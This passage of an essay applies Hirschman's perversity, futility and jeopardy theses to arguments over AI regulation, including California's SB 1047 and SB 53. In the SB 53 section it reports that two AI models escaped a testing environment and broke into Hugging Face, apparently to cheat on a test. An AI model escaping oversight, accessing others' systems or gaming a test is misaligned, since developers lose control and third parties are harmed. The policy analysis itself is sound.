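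**Existing law is enough.** None of the four documents quite makes this argument, although Lekas wanted to hold people who misuse AI accountable instead. Classing the argument as futility would be misleading, because it implies that current law already deals with the problem. Last replied that cyberattacks and biological weapons are already illegal, and that the bill would add a way to prevent harm before it occurs. If Kohler and Klaus are right about negligence law, the bill would have changed less than either side suggested. An opponent would then struggle to argue that the same duty of care repeated existing law and would also be disastrous.

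One remaining objection, that developers should not answer for their users' crimes, is about fairness. The Chamber of Progress page quotes Ball's comparison with prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang, while Last compared the bill to safety testing for cars and medicines. Another is Ball's suspicion that the bill was about making legislators "feel important", which attacks their motives. It is a small example of persuasion through character, which Shorten complained that Hirschman's scheme ignores.

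### Catastrophe and present harms

Opponents also said the bill dealt with remote disasters while AI was already doing harm. Lekas wanted legislators to target uses such as predictive policing with biased data, and Kohler and Klaus list disinformation, discrimination and job displacement among the more immediate problems that opponents raised.

This becomes Sunstein's argument from distraction only if talk of catastrophe draws attention away from those problems. Lekas didn't say that it did, and the legislative record gives little support for the idea. In his veto message, Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days, so the same legislature had found time for both. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts more than 100 AI-related laws that 38 states passed in a year, most of them on consumer protection and bias. We can't know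 what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned catastrophe, but if either subject crowded out the other, the known risks seem to have crowded out catastrophe.

The distraction argument assumes that a better law is available. Salib (2025) addresses that assumption in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, a commentary on the Institute for Law and AI's website. He mainly defends a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act, and treats the campaign against SB 1047 as an earlier case of the mistake the RAISE Act's opponents were making. He grants that the usual criticisms are not wrong "exactly", but argues that they apply to any law. Every statute has some vague terms, every regulator is short of resources, and every compliance cost is harder on small companies than on large ones.

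This is a better reason for suspicion than the repetition Hirschman pointed to, because an objection that applies equally to every law isn't enough to reject a particular one. Salib concluded that rejecting such a bill makes sense only if critics can describe a better one and have some reason to expect it. Otherwise the likely result is a worse law or none.

Salib was writing for people who already believe that AI could cause a disaster, and he counted Ball among them. His argument is much weaker against someone who thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify a law, which was Ball's position in this post. It also doesn't address objections specific to the bill, such as its effect on open-source models.

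### What SB 53 has shown so far

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so there was no way to test whether its critics were right. He then convened a group of experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, SB 53 requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days.

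SB 53 lacks much of what opponents disliked about SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened SB 53 and that liability provisions were among the losses. SB 53 is therefore a mild test, because the stronger bill might have done damage even if this one does not.

The law has not visibly slowed the industry. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment assessment, describes striking advances in mathematics and coding during the law's first year. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to expand the law by requiring companies to monitor new models during training and testing, which it probably would not have done if it found the law crippling. However, an expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its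 competitors, which is close to what the Chamber of Progress's ally had feared.

The evidence so far also goes against fears of a patchwork of state laws. Salib predicted that other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to invent an incompatible one. New York and Illinois now have their own laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these and California's as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

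The objection that the risk is unproven has weakened the most. Mission Local reports that in 2024 eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) also covered incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta. These incidents show that models can escape their developers' control and attack other people's systems. Ball had promised to reconsider if such evidence appeared. The incidents fell far short of mass casualties, though, so they don't prove that the worst fears are justified.

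The hacks also made it harder to argue that existing law is enough. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that lawmakers and legal experts were still debating whether a company can be held liable under current computer-crime and consumer-protection law for what its AI agents do.

The state concluded that the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener argued that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would arguably have required a report, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. It is much less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. Its ban on releasing risky models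 exempted testing, and OpenAI was testing these models when they escaped, though the bill's duties to secure a model before training might have helped.

Newsom's warning about false security therefore applies to the law he signed at least as well as to the one he vetoed. Before the hack, Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) had made a similar charge about another part of SB 53. But the perverse version of the warning, in which a partial law makes everyone complacent, doesn't match what happened next. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, a move that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). It is harder to say whether anyone was complacent in the ten months before the hack.

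Two of the critics' predictions have held up better. California is still building the system of standards and auditors that Lekas and Ball said was missing in 2024. Ball also suspected that a first law would lead to others, and that seems to be happening. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, and limits on AI that designs its own successors.

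The governor's office cites the recent incidents as its reason, so the existence of SB 53 may have had little to do with it. Also, Ball's forecast counts against the first law only if the later rules are bad. One new recommendation is that companies develop procedures for shutting down their models, which SB 1047 would have required.

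## Arguments against AI, and the reformers' own rhetoric

In the debate over SB 1047, it was clear who wanted the change, because a senator had proposed a bill and other people opposed it. This is less clear in arguments about AI in general. If regulation is the reform, the people who resist it are reactionaries in Hirschman's sense, but if AI itself is the change, the reactionaries are AI's critics, including many who want regulation.

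### Who is the reactionary?

In the 1988 lecture, Hirschman traced the word "reaction" to Newton's third law of motion. The word was neutral until the French Revolution. It then became an insult because most people, even many who deplored the Revolution's excesses, believed that history was moving forward and that the Revolution was part of that movement. Calling someone a reactionary therefore assumes that we know which way is forward, and people disagree about which way that is for AI.

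The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is sure that AI is the way forward. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his complaint about a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, conducted under names such as "existential risk" and "tech ethics". In his view, the safety advocates are the reactionaries. Someone who sees regulation as progress would instead apply that label to Jonathan Reynolds, the British Business Secretary. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Reynolds made this futility argument as a minister in office, although Hirschman expected such arguments mostly from groups out of power.

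Hirschman's cases were civil rights, the vote and the welfare state, the three stages in Marshall's history of citizenship. People campaigned for these reforms, and governments adopted them for purposes their supporters stated publicly. Companies, by contrast, introduce AI to sell it. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that we shouldn't let corporations decide unilaterally how society uses AI. The reforms also gave power to more people, whereas a few companies control generative AI, as Evgeny Morozov notes in a Boston Review essay (2024).

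The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon cites a survey in which over 80 percent of workers said they used AI tools their employers had not authorized, so nobody had imposed AI on those workers.

It matters more for the typology that a law usually has a stated aim, because a critic can claim that something will backfire or achieve nothing only if it has an aim. A general-purpose technology has about as many aims as it has users, so critics of AI have to take one from the companies' promises.

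The three theses can still apply here, provided the critic says which promise is at issue. The label "reactionary" is less useful. It can still describe someone's position on a particular proposal, but it makes little sense for a whole camp, since the same person may welcome AI in medicine, oppose it in schools and want Congress to regulate both. Shorten's alternative label, conservatism, fits many critics of AI better.

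### The three theses turned against AI

**Perversity.** The argument here is that AI will weaken the abilities it is meant to extend. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of faculty and students at Boston University, take it seriously, though their essay attacks several other popular arguments against AI. They worry that people will lose skills, and that students will lose their education, as they hand more of their thinking to language models. But they say they don't know whether AI will enhance human thought instead.

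Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recalls that Socrates had the same worry about writing, which he feared would "create forgetfulness" because learners would stop using their memories. He was probably right that people who can write things down memorize less, but writing let them know far more. Whether a lost skill counts as a perverse effect depends on what the tool was for. An accountant who works with a calculator and forgets long division loses very little, but a student who has a chatbot write an essay defeats the purpose of the exercise, since the teacher has no use for the essay itself.

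**Futility.** Morozov describes a group of "AI futilitarians" who enjoyed explaining why AI would never succeed. Hubert Dreyfus, an early philosophical critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that even routine tasks depend on cultural knowledge that nobody can write down as rules. Morozov thought in 2024 that the futilitarians' position was already in crisis, partly because generative AI works on very different principles from those the philosophers had attacked.

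By late 2026, after the year's advances in mathematics and coding, the claim that AI doesn't work was no longer credible. Even people who defend AI's usefulness have underestimated it. Kumar and colleagues, for example, wrote that language models on their own are "incapable of cutting-edge research", which is now false, at least in mathematics.

The Philosophical Salon essay also argues that *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, contradicts itself. The book says that AI "does not work" for most people on earth, yet it documents translators and illustrators who have lost work to it. These claims conflict only if "does not work" means that the output is worthless, because a company may replace a good translator with a worse but cheaper machine. Bender has at times come close to that extreme claim, comparing language models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

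Hirschman's futility thesis, however, was about changes that happen but leave the underlying problem in place. Mosca and Pareto didn't deny that elections took place, but said that a few people would go on ruling anyway. The equivalent claim about AI is that it will work without solving the social problem. Excellent tutoring software could reach every school, for example, and poor children would remain just as far behind. Progress in AI's abilities does little to refute that claim.

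Some opponents of AI also use the futility thesis against moderate reformers. Compact's *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here* argues that AI is changing human life irrevocably, and that laws to redistribute income or transfer control of the technology will do little about its harmful effects.

**Jeopardy.** In the early 1470s the Venetian monk and scribe Filippo de Strata appealed to the city's ruler against the printing press. He feared for the morals of young readers and for his craft, and his monastery earned money from handwritten books. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in the 1810s for similar reasons. According to Transformer, many were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades the law had once protected. Their complaint is closer to Hirschman's strict definition of jeopardy than it first appears, because the machines threatened something earlier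 workers had won.

Transformer uses both stories to predict that the backlash against AI will fail, because many more people gain from a cheaper product than lose a job to it. That prediction may be correct, but a protest that fails can still be justified. In the decades before the 1840s, British productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards lagged. The Luddites had good reason to fear for their own livelihoods, even though later generations became much richer. One of the better arguments against AI, according to Kumar and colleagues, is the similar fear that it could cause mass unemployment faster than the economy can adapt.

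The political version comes closest to Hirschman's examples. Bailey, who calls on communities to mobilize against AI, says AI promises a quick fix that removes any need for "human or social deliberation". If so, a new technology would endanger democracy, itself a hard-won reform. Bailey overstates the case, since people can still deliberate about AI, as they did in the fight over SB 1047. The danger is greater where officials let an AI system make decisions that citizens used to argue about.

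### The reformers' three arguments

Hirschman also criticized the stock arguments of progressives, and in The American Prospect he matched each one with a reactionary thesis. When reactionaries say that a reform will backfire, progressives reply that disaster will follow without it (imminent danger). When reactionaries say that it will endanger an older achievement, progressives reply that the two will strengthen each other (the synergy illusion). When reactionaries say that nothing can change, progressives reply that history is already moving their way (history on our side). In AI debates, supporters of regulation and supporters of faster development both use these progressive arguments, since both see themselves as reformers.

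Hirschman objected to the imminent-danger argument because it demands immediate action "regardless of the consequences". The 2023 open letter that Leach mentions has this urgency. It called on all AI labs to "immediately pause" training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Michael Lind (2026) treats such alarm as hysteria and argues that existing laws, with some modifications, are adequate.

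Some disasters are imminent, however. A review of Hirschman's book in Chronicles gives the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in mainland China and ended up in exile on Taiwan. Hirschman thought reformers could easily drop the argument from imminent danger and say instead that their policies were right and just. That is good advice for someone who wants to help the poor, because poverty is reason enough to act even if there is no threat of revolution. It doesn't work for a law against AI catastrophes, because the danger is the whole reason for the law. Its supporters have to argue from danger, so they should say how likely it is and what their remedy would cost.

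Andreessen makes the same kind of argument for speed. He writes in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", presumably because AI will save lives and people will die while they wait for it. The weak point is the word "any". Suppose AI would save 10,000 lives a year from the day it arrives. A one-year delay would then lead to 10,000 deaths. But if the same delay cut the chance of an accident that kills ten million people by one percentage point, it would save 100,000 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but they show that Andreessen needs an estimate of the danger as much as his opponents do.

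Hirschman's example of the synergy illusion was the claim that we don't have to choose between economic growth and environmental protection. The AI equivalent is the claim that safety rules always help innovation. Serious writers tend to claim less. Abiri points to research showing that regulation can often lead to innovation, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that some scholars see well-designed regulation as a stimulus, but warns that regulation also carries risks. A politician who drops the qualifications "often" and "well-designed" is promising something that the research doesn't support.

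The legal scholar Jiawei Zhang makes an industry version of this argument in *Nirvana AI Governance*, writing that companies under enough market pressure will improve their models and reduce the risks "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". Zhang thinks self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement. Self-regulation could plausibly reduce a chatbot's wrong answers, but ordinary users can't see whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

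Hirschman worried about the practical effects of such claims. People who believe that nothing stands in the way of their reform can come to feel that nothing should. When an obstacle appears, they may be willing to sacrifice it, and so prove the jeopardy thesis right.

The witness who told the Senate that the AI genie was out of the bottle was making a futility argument against regulation. If AI is the reform, the same sentence is a claim that history is on its side. Under both theses, opposition is useless, and they differ only in what the speaker regards as the change. Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, discuss a more modest use of history, in which earlier technological revolutions are a reason for governments to understand AI before they regulate it.

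### The red flag laws

Andreessen has also compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century red flag laws, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of a vehicle. The comparison suggests that rules on AI will one day look just as silly. John Quiggin (2026), in *The red flag (not that one)*, replies that Parliament originally passed the laws because of steam traction engines, which might frighten horses, and not because of cars. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, some years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car, and repealed the rest in 1896, when England had a few dozen cars at most.

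These dates show that the flag did not hold back the petrol car. But the rest of the law was still in force when the first cars appeared, and it may be part of the reason England had so few.

The later part of Quiggin's story favors regulation. Drivers largely ignored the speed limits that replaced the old laws, and Parliament abolished those limits in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists. The next year the government introduced and enforced a 30-mile-per-hour limit in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10 percent in the first year. Annual deaths are now below 2,000, thanks also to safer cars and better roads and medicine.

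Quiggin's history is a useful answer to anyone who thinks safety rules and a successful technology can't coexist, but it is less helpful about catastrophes. Britain could abolish its speed limits, count the deaths and then restore the limits. With AI, that method would work for frequent, fairly small harms, but not for one large enough to prevent a second attempt.

A different precedent can also lead to the opposite conclusion. One reader replied to the Transformer article that Plato was wrong about writing, but that critics of algorithmic social media were "essentially correct".

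### Three fallacies of AI policymakers

Zhang's essay is a catalogue like Hirschman's, but it criticizes the arguments of people who want to regulate. It adapts a 1969 article by the economist Harold Demsetz, who criticized the habit of comparing the real world with an ideal one and concluding that the real world needs fixing. He called this the nirvana approach and found three fallacies in it.

Zhang applies each of them to AI. Policymakers who believe that *the grass is always greener on the other side* see the faults of machines or companies and assume, without checking, that human reviewers or governments will do better. Those who expect a *free lunch* forget that their remedy has downsides. Zhang's example is the Chinese rule on chatbots discussed earlier. Those who think that *people could be different* measure AI against a world in which people behave perfectly. Some rules, for instance,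 would require AI to explain its decisions more fully than we ask people to explain theirs, even though human brains are also hard to inspect.

Like Hirschman, Zhang criticizes ways of thinking and doesn't claim to refute any particular proposal. But "fallacy" is a stronger accusation than "perversity thesis", because a fallacy is a mistake by definition, while a perversity argument may be correct. A critic who uses Zhang's labels therefore has to show that someone made the mistake. For example, a legislator who has compared the error rates of doctors and machines and still wants a doctor to check the diagnosis has not committed a fallacy.

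The fallacies aren't exclusive to regulators either. Zhang warns against assuming that government will do better just because companies do badly. Assuming that the market will do better because government is slow and inexpert is equally wrong, and Zhang's confidence in voluntary improvement comes close to that. A determined reader could find many errors on either side, and the number would depend mostly on how hard that reader looked.

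### Hirschman's standard for debate

Hirschman ended up recommending that both sides look for the risks of acting and of not acting, assess them, and guard against them as far as they can. Both sides should also admit that nobody can know for certain what harm either course will do.

This requires working out the risks on both sides, not just mentioning them in a speech. Andreessen would have to estimate the deaths that faster development might cause as well as those that delay might cause. Someone who wants a pause would have to ask what patients would lose and whether the work would move abroad.

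Hirschman didn't want this search to go on forever. In The American Prospect he warned that reformers can become "paralyzed by imaginary fears", and that they can't foresee every problem or remedy. This is reassuring when people can correct their mistakes, as when a legislature amends a bad law or a company withdraws a faulty product from its own website. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it, but delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. The possibility of irreversible harm is therefore a reason for caution about AI, but it doesn't automatically favor the slower course.

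In the book's closing passage, quoted in Resilience Alliance's *Hirschman's Rhetoric of Reaction*, Hirschman wrote that people in a democratic debate should be ready to change their opinions when they hear new arguments or learn new facts. Many debates are instead a "dialogue of the deaf". Dean Ball partly met Hirschman's standard when he promised to reconsider if evidence of serious danger appeared.
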